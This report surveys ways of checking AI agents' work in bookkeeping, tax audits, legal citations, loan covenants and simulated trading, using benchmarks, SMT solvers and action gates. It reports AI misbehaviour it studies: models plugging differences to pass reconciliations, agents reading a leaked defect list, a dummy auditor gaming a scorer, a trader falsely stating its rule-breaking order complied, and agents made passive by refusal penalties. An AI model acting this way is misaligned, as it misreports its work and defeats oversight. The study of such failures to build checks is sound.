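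The first round of feedback raised the accuracy of reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. But the rate at which they detected contradictory documents fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. The subset had only 23 contradictory records, so these drops correspond to about three, four and twelve records, and only Haiku's is large enough to be alarming by itself. A second round increased Gemini's drop to 22 points while adding only three more points of accuracy.

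Tumpati and colleagues attribute the drop to the feedback. A model that misses a contradiction at first receives a list of differences to resolve, which encourages it to make the figures agree instead of questioning the documents. The same problem could arise in a real close. If the books are €400 short of the bank balance, an agent can post €400 to "miscellaneous income" and pass the reconciliation without finding the cause. A firm should therefore check for contradictions between documents before it returns any differences to the agent, and send unexplained adjustments to a person.

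Errors can also carry over from one month to the next, which FinBalance doesn't test because each record starts with correct opening balances. An earlier benchmark, AccountingBench, covered a longer period, using a year of a real business's finances. The AI research group Penrose Labs built it in 2025 to test whether popular models could close the books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that they could not do so accurately. Models have improved since then, but none scored above 85% in a 2026 test by the software vendor DualEntry (*Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, 2026). DualEntry's accounting tasks may also be easier than closing a full year's books.

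### Pricing errors in fines

A percentage score weights every error equally, but one mistake may cost a company far more than another. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) measures errors in money instead. Its test environment, malha, generates a year of records for an invented Brazilian company, including invoices, a ledger, monthly balances, two statutory filings and scanned documents. It then inserts defects and recalculates the figures that depend on them, so most defects leave the books consistent. An agent auditing the company must report each defect with the record that proves it.

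The study compares agents with a rules engine that checks the layout of the filings, the accounting invariants and whether the filings agree with each other. The engine can find 11 types of defect, such as duplicate entries or an invoice missing from the books. It has no rules for defects that call for more judgment, such as a private expense booked as a business cost or a sale recorded in the wrong period. Later versions of malha added four types of defect that are visible only in the scans.

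An auditor's expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{d\ \text{missed}}E(d)+c\,n$$

where $E(d)$ is the expected cost of missing defect $d$, $n$ is the number of false alarms and $c$ is the cost of investigating one, set at 250 reais. For errors in presentation, the law's fine is 0.5% of the company's annual revenue. For most defects that need judgment, the cost is the amount involved plus a 75% penalty, multiplied by the chance that the tax authority notices, which the main analysis assumes to be 15%. Missing an invalid tax credit of 40,000 reais would therefore cost $0.15\times1.75\times40{,}000=10{,}500$ reais, as much as 42 false alarms. The detection rate and the cost of a false alarm are assumptions, and some of the results depend on them.

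### Agents against rules

In the first study, the agents could read a file that named the types of defect in each company, and they did so in most of the runs that Theodoro and Theodoro examined. The researchers now treat those results as exploratory. They fixed the leak and repeated the test on 30 companies with GLM-5.3 Flash, an inexpensive model. The agent could call the rules engine at any time, but its average loss was 35,155 reais per company, compared with 15,719 for the engine alone. Submitting no findings would have meant a loss of 39,086.

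The second study took that choice away from the agent. The rules engine ran first, outside the agent's budget of tool calls, and its findings counted whatever the agent did next. The same model's loss fell to 5,699 reais. Other changes must explain part of the improvement, because the new version also let the agent search the records with database queries, see the scans and cite evidence from a tamper-evident log. Running the rules first is still sensible, because a check that an agent may skip guarantees nothing. In the leaky first study, agents used up their calls without reporting anything in roughly 40% of runs, even though they had the list of defect types.

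The agent's lead over rules disappeared when Theodoro and Theodoro improved the rules. They added text patterns for the scanned documents and four new rules for the accounts. One of these compares the date on a document with the month in which the company recorded it, to find transactions booked in the wrong period. The table gives the average loss per company in reais:

| | Clean scans | Slightly degraded scans | Heavily degraded scans |
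|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules engine | 15,719 | 15,719 | 15,719 |
| Original rules, then the agent | 5,699 | 6,447 | 5,986 |
| Stronger rules, no agent | 108 | 1,858 | 4,937 |

No agent had a lower loss than the stronger rules at any level of scan quality, although the gap on heavily degraded scans is small enough to be chance. The rules' loss of 108 reais is far lower than a firm could expect in practice, because Theodoro and Theodoro wrote them after studying failures on these same companies, and the rules share a list of keywords with the program that inserts the defects. The comparison mostly shows that a firm should improve its rules before crediting an agent with finding defects they miss.

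A third study, on new companies, is also exploratory because its scoring program could confirm only 121 of the 123 inserted defects, failing a condition set in advance. On 60 companies with heavily degraded scans, adding an agent to the stronger rules found 9 more real defects but raised 123 more false alarms. Adding the agent was slightly cheaper on average at 250 reais per false alarm, but the rules alone were cheaper above 581 reais. The agent was told in its instructions that rejected findings carried no penalty, which may have encouraged the false alarms.

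The same model was more useful when it only transcribed each scanned page and the stronger rules did the auditing. This setup found 121 defects. At 54 companies it cost less than combining the rules with the agent, and it cost more at none. For a firm with messy documents, better transcription is therefore a more promising first step than an agent that searches for errors.

The best result for an agent came from 30 companies whose defects had new wording. The stronger rules lost 15,426 reais per company there, while the agent lost 7,912. The whole difference came from delivery stamps that spelled out the month, because the rules recognized only dates with slashes. One more date pattern would probably have fixed that. Without the delivery stamps, the rules lost slightly less overall, but the difference was not statistically clear. The agent found 20 of the 45 defects whose wording changed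 in meaning, and the rules found none.

### Faults in the scoring, and a model that reported nothing

One version of the scoring program required different field names for confirming a warning than the agents' instructions specified, and 228 of 243 attempts failed. These false rejects at the simplest layer of checking made the agents look unable to detect gaps in numbered records. After Theodoro and Theodoro corrected the field names and improved the instructions, one agent went from finding none of 12 such gaps to finding 11.

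A false accept was potentially more serious. The program credited a finding if it named the right type of defect and at least one of its citations pointed to the right record. Theodoro and Theodoro wrote a dummy auditor that reported every type of defect for every company and cited every record that might be relevant. It received credit for 66 of 71 defects, and its loss of 9,119 reais was well below the original engine's. When they limited each finding to three citations, the dummy received credit for only one defect. The limit barely changed the real agents' results because they cited few records, but training on the score without the limit would have rewarded the dummy's strategy.

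Theodoro and Theodoro also tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the priced reward. The model first imitated worked examples and then practiced with GRPO. In early attempts, every run in a group earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. A corrected version gave partial rewards during the audit, and the runs began to differ. But on 30 test companies, the trained model reported no findings of its own, and its loss was 19,645 reais, the same as before GRPO. The rules engine alone had a smaller loss of 15,719 reais, because this version left some of the engine's warnings for the model to confirm and the model never confirmed them.

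This result is weak evidence about priced rewards in general because it comes from a single training run, and the training setup had cut off the part of the examples that showed how to report a finding. It does show why a firm should check a trained agent's behavior as well as its training statistics. The imitation stage ended with a low error, but the resulting model made correctly formatted queries until its budget ran out.

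### Checking that a case exists and that it supports the claim

Courts increasingly receive filings that cite decisions that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The number of affected filings is probably much higher, since one ruling can cover several filings and the database leaves out anything that no court noticed.

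A program can catch an invented case by looking up its citation in a database of decisions. But a citation has to do more than exist, and each further requirement needs a different check:

| Error in the filing | Look up the case | Search the decision for the quotation | Read the decision against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case is invented | Catches it | No decision to search | No decision to read |
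| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the reader checks the wording |
| The case is real but held something else | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

A validator can do the first two checks if it allows for some differences in punctuation and omitted words in quotations. The last check generally needs a lawyer or a model judge, because even an exact quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissenting opinion or leaves out the sentence that limits it.

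In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case from December 2025, Charlotin's database records one invented decision and three misrepresented ones. Checking whether the cited cases existed would have caught only the invented one. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations are the most common type of error in the database, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, among others. That ranking may partly reflect how easy each type is to detect. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to find that a lawyer misdescribed it.

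Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but included quotations that did not appear in them. After learning of this, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. A validator that searches the cited cases for each quotation would have failed the first version and passed the second, which had no quotations to check. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI, to pay $2,500 personally.

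Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A program can check that an authority exists by looking it up. How much of the citation's accuracy it can check depends on whether "accurately cited" means only a correct reference or also a fair account of the decision. Neither requirement covers invented facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Only comparing the filing with the trial record would expose the invented testimony.

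For an agent that drafts filings, the lookup and the quotation search take so little effort that a firm can require every citation to pass both. The firm can also require the agent to attach the passage it relies on for each claim, so that a reviewer can check the claim against a paragraph instead of a whole decision. The reviewer should still read some of the decisions in full, because the agent chooses which passage to attach. The two automatic checks are riskier as training rewards. An agent rewarded only for citing real cases and quoting them exactly could learn to attach real but irrelevant cases to any claim, much as Gemini 3 Flash attached real but wrong documents to correct journal entries.

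## Turning written rules into formulas a solver can check

An agent that monitors a loan has to check every quarter whether the borrower is meeting the contract's covenants, which are financial conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. A programmer could write a validator for one covenant in minutes, but a bank may hold thousands of loans with different wording. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) says the dominant approach is to put the rule's text in a language model's prompt and ask whether the case complies. The alternative is autoformalization, in which a model translates the rule into a formula once and a solver applies that formula to every later case.

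### Why translate a rule only once

A model that works from the text of a rule has to interpret it each time, and irrelevant details can change the result. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one kind of fast policy-checking model varied by up to 7.4 percentage points depending on the order in which the same policies appeared.

Models also make mistakes in the calculation that follows. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter model about borrowers' compliance and financial headroom. It answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall 20% before a breach, but only 52.2% when the borrower was 1 to 5% beyond a limit, which is when a lender most needs a correct answer.

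A formula commits to one interpretation of a rule, in a form that people can inspect. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a contract review system, notes that legal experts can correct one part of a formal rule without affecting unrelated rules. But some of the benefit comes from clarifying the rule rather than from the logic. Giving a model a more explicit version of the rule raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, even though the model still made the final decision.

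A wrong formula gives wrong answers every quarter until someone notices, so translating a rule once makes sense only if the firm checks the translation carefully.

### One covenant worked through

Suppose a loan agreement requires "total debt to EBITDA of not more than 3.0". EBITDA is a measure of earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. With $D$ for debt and $E$ for earnings, the formula is

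$$\varphi:\quad D\le 3.0\,E$$

To find the borrower's status, a program fills in the reported figures and uses an SMT solver (Z3 in FormaFin) to check whether $\varphi$ can be true and whether it can be false. The borrower complies if $\varphi$ can only be true, and is in breach if it can only be false. If both are possible because a figure is missing, the status is "undetermined".

With debt of 290 and earnings of 100 (both in millions), the ratio is 2.9 and the borrower complies. The lender also wants to know by how much. The limit allows earnings to fall to $290/3.0\approx 96.67$, which gives the earnings cushion:

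$$\frac{100-96.67}{100}\approx 3.3\%$$

The debt capacity is $3.0\times100-290=10$, so the borrower could take on another 10 million before reaching the limit. If debt were 306, the ratio would be 3.06 and the borrower would be in breach. It would need earnings of 102 to comply, so the cushion would be −2%.

A spreadsheet could do all this for one ratio. A solver becomes more useful when limits change on set dates or after certain events, and when a firm wants to compare two formulas for the same clause. To compare them, the solver searches for a case where they give different verdicts. If it finds one, it returns that case as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent, even for figures that nobody thought to test.

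The proof covers only the range of cases that the solver searches. Hall and Eiers restrict their proofs to ratios with positive denominators, where the ratio test and the formula above always agree. The two can disagree when the denominator is negative. If a borrower has debt of 290 and a loss of 100, the ratio is −2.9, which is "not more than 3.0". But $D\le3.0E$ is false because 290 is greater than −300, so the borrower is in breach under the formula. This difference would matter to a lender, because a borrower making losses may be close to default.

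### How FormaFin trains a model to write formulas

Loan data is often confidential, so a lender may prefer a small model that runs on its own computers. Small models write poor formulas without training, and loan agreements don't come with correct formulas to learn from. FormaFin gets around this by using the limits stated in each covenant, which determine how a correct formula must behave. It has four steps:

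1. A larger "teacher" model translates 1,000 clauses from credit agreements filed with the SEC. Automatic checks remove formulas that don't parse or that use undeclared parameters, and a separate model removes those it judges unfaithful to the clause. The small model learns to imitate the remaining 789.
2. The teacher lists the financial items, limits, dates and conditions in a second set of clauses. Hall and Eiers keep the 828 clauses whose thresholds and dates all appear in the text. The small model writes four formulas for each clause, and Z3 tests every formula 2% inside each limit, at the limit and 2% outside it.
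3. GRPO trains the model on the results. A formula earns nothing if it fails to parse or has the wrong parameters. Otherwise its reward is $r=0.3+0.7s$, where $s$ is the share of tests it passes.
4. Z3 compares the formulas of two separately trained models. The lender uses a formula without review only if Z3 proves that the two are equivalent. An analyst handles the other clauses, with a counterexample as a guide.

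For a limit of 3.0, the tests use ratios of 2.94, 3.0 and 3.06. A correct formula allows the first two and rejects the third. The table works out the reward for one correct formula and three wrong ones:

| Formula requires | 2.94 | 3.0 | 3.06 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ratio of at most 3.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
| A ratio below 3.0 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.77 |
| Nothing, so every borrower complies | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.77 |
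| A ratio of at most 3.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |

A formula that passes two of the three tests gets a reward of $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{2}{3}\approx0.77$, whether it has a small error at the boundary or is useless. This flaw in partial credit seems to do little harm. Hall and Eiers also tried rewarding only formulas that passed every test, and final accuracy was almost the same (95.0% against 94.8%).

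The last row is a false accept because no test falls between 3.0 and 3.05. A model is unlikely to write a limit of 3.05 when the clause gives 3.0, but a similar gap caused problems in an early version of FormaFin, which accepted any list of parameters and did not fix the reporting date during the tests. After training, 48 of the model's 143 formulas left out the date, and its accuracy was 58.4% when the scorer required the full list of parameters.

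### How accurate the formulas are

Hall and Eiers built CovenantBench, a benchmark with 143 covenants from borrowers that never appear in the training data. They constructed 1,064 certificates of borrowers' figures and asked 2,527 questions about status, cushion and debt capacity. To set the reference answers, they had two models translate each clause independently and kept only the clauses on which the translations agreed exactly.

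| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Reads the clause and answers | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reads the clause and answers | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reads the clause and answers | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Writes a formula, no training | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Writes a formula, teacher examples only | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Writes a formula, then trains on a judge's verdicts | 91.4% |
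| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Writes a formula, then trains on solver tests | 94.8% |

The small model improved most on the earnings cushion, from 34.1% when it answered directly to 95.0% with formulas. The judge and the solver worked equally well as rewards for the first 250 training steps, but then accuracy under the judge stalled near 91%. By then the remaining errors were small, such as a wrong threshold. A judge reading a formula can easily overlook such an error, but testing the formula at the limit exposes it.

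The case for formulas is weaker when the alternative is a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions correctly by reading the clauses directly. That figure is probably too high, because the model also produced one of the two sets of reference translations. Even so, a lender that can send its data to a frontier model may gain little accuracy from a small model's formulas, and would use them mainly to keep the interpretation fixed and open to inspection.

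Real covenants are also harder than those in CovenantBench. The benchmark includes only clauses on which two models agreed, which favors simple ones. FormaFin's accuracy was 88.8% on the 27 clauses with date schedules or conditions, compared with 96.3% on the rest. The benchmark also supplies EBITDA as a single figure, whereas an analyst may have to work through a long definition to calculate it.

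### Formulas that pass every test and are still wrong

Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the correct result for every benchmark certificate. Z3 proved that 50 of them, about one in eight, differed from the reference on some other certificate. Of these 50, 47 applied a covenant before its effective date, a case no benchmark certificate covered. Most such errors would probably do little harm, because a lender has little reason to test a covenant before it takes effect.

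Hall and Eiers also ran a broader test, trying 1,000 random certificates on each of the 71 formulas that Z3 had proved different from the reference, and found the difference in all but two. A firm without a solver could therefore get much of the benefit by comparing two models' formulas on many random cases, as long as it varies the dates as well as the amounts.

In practice there is no reference formula, so FormaFin relies on agreement between models. Two training runs of the same 7B model produced equivalent formulas for 132 of the 143 covenants (92%). Accuracy was 98.4% on those covenants and 38.4% on the other 11, so disagreement is a good reason to call an analyst. Agreement is less conclusive, because only 113 of the 132 agreed formulas matched the reference. Of the other 19, 16 differed from it only on or before the day a limit took effect. The two runs had also started from the same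 partly trained model, so they could share its mistakes.

Models from different families agreed on only 78 to 79% of covenants, but they correctly answered 99.9 to 100% of the questions about the covenants they agreed on. An analyst using that pairing would have to review about 30 of the 143 covenants instead of 11. The extra reviews are worthwhile because each happens once, while the formula may run every quarter for years.

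The formulas can also check another model's answers. They caught between 98.0 and 99.7% of the errors made by six open models, and 95.6% of those made by Claude Sonnet 5.5. But they also flagged 5.7% of Sonnet's correct answers. Because Sonnet made only about 76 errors, the false alarms (roughly 140) outnumbered the errors caught (72). Using only the formulas on which two models agree would cut the false alarms to at most 0.8% of correct answers.

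### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A model first turns the policy document into formulas, which the company's staff can inspect and correct. Three models then translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. If their translations differ in meaning, the service by default reports that the answer is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver marks the answer "valid" only if the conclusion must follow from the premises and the policy.

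One of their examples shows why "must follow" is a demanding test. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can buy credits in batches of five at 60 cents each. Each credit is worth a dollar toward the price, and credits can cover up to half of it. Using credits lowers the senior discount to 25%.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in, and a chatbot wrongly says no. The total with tax is $35.75 without credits, but about $35.34 with 15 credits. With the credits, the price before tax is $38.125. The credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that price, and the senior pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. The solver found this option, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

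An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. They compared it with several alternatives, including a panel of three model judges that had to agree unanimously:

| | AWS service | Panel of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 169 (14.9%) | 366 (32.4%) |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 10 (1.8%) | 30 (5.4%) |
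| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.2% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A check that never approved anything would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report how many correct answers a check approves. The service made a third as many wrong approvals as the judges, but mainly because it approved less than half as many answers overall. It failed to approve about 85% of the correct answers in this test, although AWS's announcement *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses.

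The service is therefore suited to use as a gate in work where a wrong approval would be very harmful and people have time to review many escalations. A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although the service itself judged the answers. According to its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings, so a firm must write its own code to block an answer.

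A model wrote the formulas in the main test without human correction, but corrections can improve such formulas. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none in 62 tests. Some problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify, and a formula has to encode one reading.

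### Legislation written as code

Some governments have people write legal rules as computer programs, a practice known as rules as code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a rules-as-code initiative in 2018, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. The Australian state of New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code in 2020 and built a compliance tool on it.

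Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala around the way statutes typically state a general rule and then add exceptions. In Catala, each exception stays separate from the general rule and takes priority when it applies, whereas in an ordinary program, a new exception can force the programmer to rewrite the general rule's conditions. Each piece of Catala code also sits beside the legal text it implements, so a lawyer can compare them.

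Writing a rule as code can expose faults in existing software, though accounts of one well-known case differ. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that coding the rules in Catala revealed a bug in the official program for French family benefits. Bae's *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Catala matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another framework for coding such rules. Language models can now help write the code. In a study cited in *Closing the Loop*, 88.8% of the Catala programs that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law were syntactically valid, but valid syntax is only the minimum requirement for a correct program.

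Bae also tests whether a law written as a program matches practice. Korean firms that count as small or medium enterprises receive tax and other benefits. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision outside the main text let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae compared the program's classifications with the status that listed companies had disclosed, using 10,901 annual records. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

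The disclosures also helped with the disputed question of whether those firms could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. Two readings of the law gave different answers in 189 of the records, and the disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. This is useful evidence of how companies understood the rule, but companies can make the same mistake, and their disclosures don't bind a court.

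### What no solver can show

A solver can compare a formula only with other formulas, each of which depends on a reading of the text, so it cannot show that a formula matches what the rule's drafters meant. FormaFin's 94.8% accuracy therefore measures agreement with two models' shared reading of the covenants, and no lawyer checked that reading.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried to check more closely whether formulas preserve the meaning of written rules, without reference formulas to compare against. They had a model translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into formulas, translate each formula back into English, and translate that English into a second formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, and a smaller language model separately compared the English version with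 the original rule.

The smaller model judged that about 16% of the English versions were unrelated to the original or contradicted it when the rule had passed the solver's test, and about 29% when it had failed. The smaller model is an unreliable judge of legal text, so the gap matters more than the exact rates. Passing is some evidence of a faithful translation, but the test can't detect a condition lost in the first step. If the first formula leaves out an exception for emergency vehicles, the English version will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first.

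Disagreement between translations can be more informative, because it may point to a flaw in the rule. Hall and Eiers found in an earlier paper on medical device requirements, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), that translating the same requirement several times exposed ambiguities. A lender that finds an ambiguity before signing a loan can still change the wording, but after signing it needs a lawyer's view of which reading would hold up.

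AWS has moved from checking answers to setting limits on agents with a service called Greenlight, which was in preview in December 2026. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the service turns plain-language rules into fixed limits and looks for gaps and conflicts between them. Anthony (2026), in *AI agents in regulated industries revive the cloud trust debate*, quotes an AWS director as saying that customers can "mathematically prove" their agents are doing what they want. Such a proof can cover only what the customers wrote down and the service translated correctly.

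A solver also cannot show that the information it receives is true. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Adding that variable would help only if another source could establish whether the note was real.

The same applies to the loan. If the borrower reports earnings of 100 but really earned 95, the true ratio is about 3.05 and the borrower is in breach, yet the solver will correctly prove that the reported figures comply. The lender can use the earnings cushion to see how much error the verdict can tolerate. With a cushion of 3.3%, the verdict would reverse if true earnings were more than 3.3% below the reported figure, so the lender has more reason to check this borrower's accounts than those of a borrower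 with a cushion of 40%.

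## Checking actions against rules as the agent works

Some agents place orders, issue refunds or send payments, while agents that monitor loans report on what borrowers have already done. Some mistaken orders, refunds and payments are hard to reverse, so a firm can put a gate between the agent and its tools to check each action before it takes effect.

### How a gate works

The agent proposes an action, and a program that the agent can't alter checks it against the firm's rules and the current state of its records. The program then executes the action, refuses it or escalates it to a person. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other applications, has the same three outcomes under the names "allow", "deny" and "prompt". In outline, a gate works like this:

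```
handle(action):                    # the agent can call this but not edit it
    state = read_state(action)     # from the firm's systems, not the agent
    if state is incomplete:
        return escalate(action)
    verdicts = [check(action, state) for check in rules_for(action)]
    if any verdict is "refuse":
        return refuse(action, reasons)
    if any verdict is "escalate":
        return escalate(action)
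    return execute(action)
```

The gate must be the only route to the tool, so the agent must not hold a password that lets it place orders directly. A refusal includes reasons, which the agent can use to choose a different action.

Firms also have to decide what happens when a gate fails. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on an airline's customer-service agent and let an action through whenever a gate crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. For payments or medicines, escalating the action would be safer.

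### An order that broke two rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated trading account whose orders must pass a rule check. Some sessions use rules modeled on mainland China's stock market. Under these rules, an order can't execute at a price more than 10% away from the previous day's close, and a trader can't sell shares on the day it bought them.

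In one session the trader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, held 900 shares. The previous close was $102.30 and the price had jumped to $118.10, because the simulator adds a large rise on the fourth day to test the price rule. The check is simple:

$$102.30\times1.10=112.53<118.10,\qquad \frac{118.10}{102.30}-1\approx 15.4\%$$

No order at that price could pass, so the right decision was to wait. The trader noted that the price was "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell all 900 shares and wrote, "The order complies with all regulatory constraints." The gate rejected the order and flagged a second violation, because the trader had bought 100 of the shares that day.

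ReguSim keeps four things apart that a single pass or fail would combine:

| Record | In this case |
|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The price is outside the band, but the order complies |
| Attempted action | Sell 900 shares at $118.10 |
| Enforcement | Refused for two reasons, account unchanged |
| Monitoring | A separate model judges whether the gate should accept such an order |

A reviewer who checked only the explanation or only the account would have seen no sign of a problem, because the explanation contained a confident statement of compliance and the account looked normal.

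### Why a low refusal rate can mislead

Luo and colleagues ran sessions of ten simulated days with three decisions a day. They varied the market's rules, the trader's objective and whether it was instructed to be conservative or aggressive. The last row of the table below follows from the others, because a session without orders counts as having a refusal rate of zero.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
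|---|---|---|---|
| Orders refused | 8.9% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Orders refused for breaking a trading rule | 8.0% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Decisions that led to an executed order | 15.6% | 38.0% | 26.2% |
| Sessions without any order | 42.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| Orders refused, in sessions with orders | 15.5% | 12.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest overall rate mainly because it often didn't trade. With conservative instructions, it placed no orders in 85% of sessions. With aggressive instructions, all three models traded in every session, and the gate refused 14.6% of Astra's orders, 13.7% of Claude Fable's and 28.8% of Kimi's. Astra no longer leads in that comparison, though the gap between it and Claude Fable is too small to rank them. Kimi's figures are less certain because it completed only 77% of its sessions.

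The effect of pressure to make money is similarly hard to interpret, because part of it came from trading in more sessions. When the instructions made profit the only goal and told the trader to push every boundary, the refusal rate rose from 6.9% to 14.1% for Astra, from 7.2% to 13.6% for Claude Fable and from 17.6% to 24.7% for Kimi. Among sessions with orders, Kimi's rate hardly changed, while Astra's still rose from about 14% to 19%.

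### What a refusal reveals

A firm should log the actions that the gate refuses as well as those the agent executes. A supervisor who knows only that no harm occurred can't tell whether the agent follows the rules or the gate keeps stopping it. Refused actions show what the agent would have done without the gate, which matters wherever the agent can take actions that no gate covers.

The reason for a refusal also shows what to fix. DeepSeek V4 Pro had every figure it needed to see that its order was outside the price band, so the model was at fault for that error. In the second violation, however, it didn't know how many shares it had bought that day, because its prompt left out the number and it kept no memory of earlier decisions. The fix for that violation is to give the model the number.

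However, missing information doesn't seem to explain most refusals. When Luo and colleagues supplied the full state of the account, the refusal rate went from 7.7% to 7.8% for Astra and from 12.0% to 12.3% for Claude Fable, although the comparison was too small to rule out a real effect. In an earlier experiment, removing the rules from DeepSeek V4 Pro's prompt raised the share of its orders that broke a trading rule from 10.0% to 21.7%, so it still makes sense for a firm with a gate to tell the agent the rules.

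Gates sometimes refuse actions they should allow. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 refusals by their cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 refusals by their baggage-change gate were false rejects. A supervisor who counted refusals without checking them would have attributed those 40 errors to the agent.

### What happens if refusals become a penalty

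A developer might want to train an agent by penalizing every refusal. Suppose an executed order earns a reward of $b$, a refused one costs $c$, and doing nothing earns zero. If an order has a chance $p$ of passing, submitting it pays only if

$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If failed orders are penalized but passing ones earn no reward ($b=0$), the agent's best strategy is never to act. With a reward of $b=1$ and a penalty of $c=9$, it should act only when an order is more than 90% likely to pass. An idle trading agent may do little damage, but an agent that stops renewing prescriptions could harm patients. Raising $b$ encourages pointless orders, because every order that passes earns the reward. A better reward would depend on reaching the right result, which sometimes requires doing nothing.

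The penalty would also train the agent on the gate's errors. With the baggage gate, the agent would have been penalized for 40 correct actions and only 2 wrong ones. A falling refusal rate would also be hard to interpret, since the agent might have learned the rules, become passive or found harmful actions that the rules don't cover. Neither study trained agents on refusals, so the size of these effects is unknown.

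### Writing rules for a gate

A firm needs a way to write rules that both a program and a compliance officer can read. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, this rule pauses the transfer until the user confirms it. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the model examine its own plan. Self-examination is weaker because it depends on the judgment of the model that proposed the action.

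Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, carry out household tasks and drive cars. Rules written by people stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs and all hazardous household actions, made the cars obey every traffic law tested, and took only milliseconds to check. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household tasks, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Missing rules are harder to notice than overly strict ones, which produce refusals that people can complain about.

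*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to extract rules from a company's written policy. Many of the extracted rules were unusable. For example, a requirement to authenticate customers before any action also blocked the two lookup tools that the agent needed to authenticate them, so no conversation could proceed. NOMOS uses an ordinary program to find such faults, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

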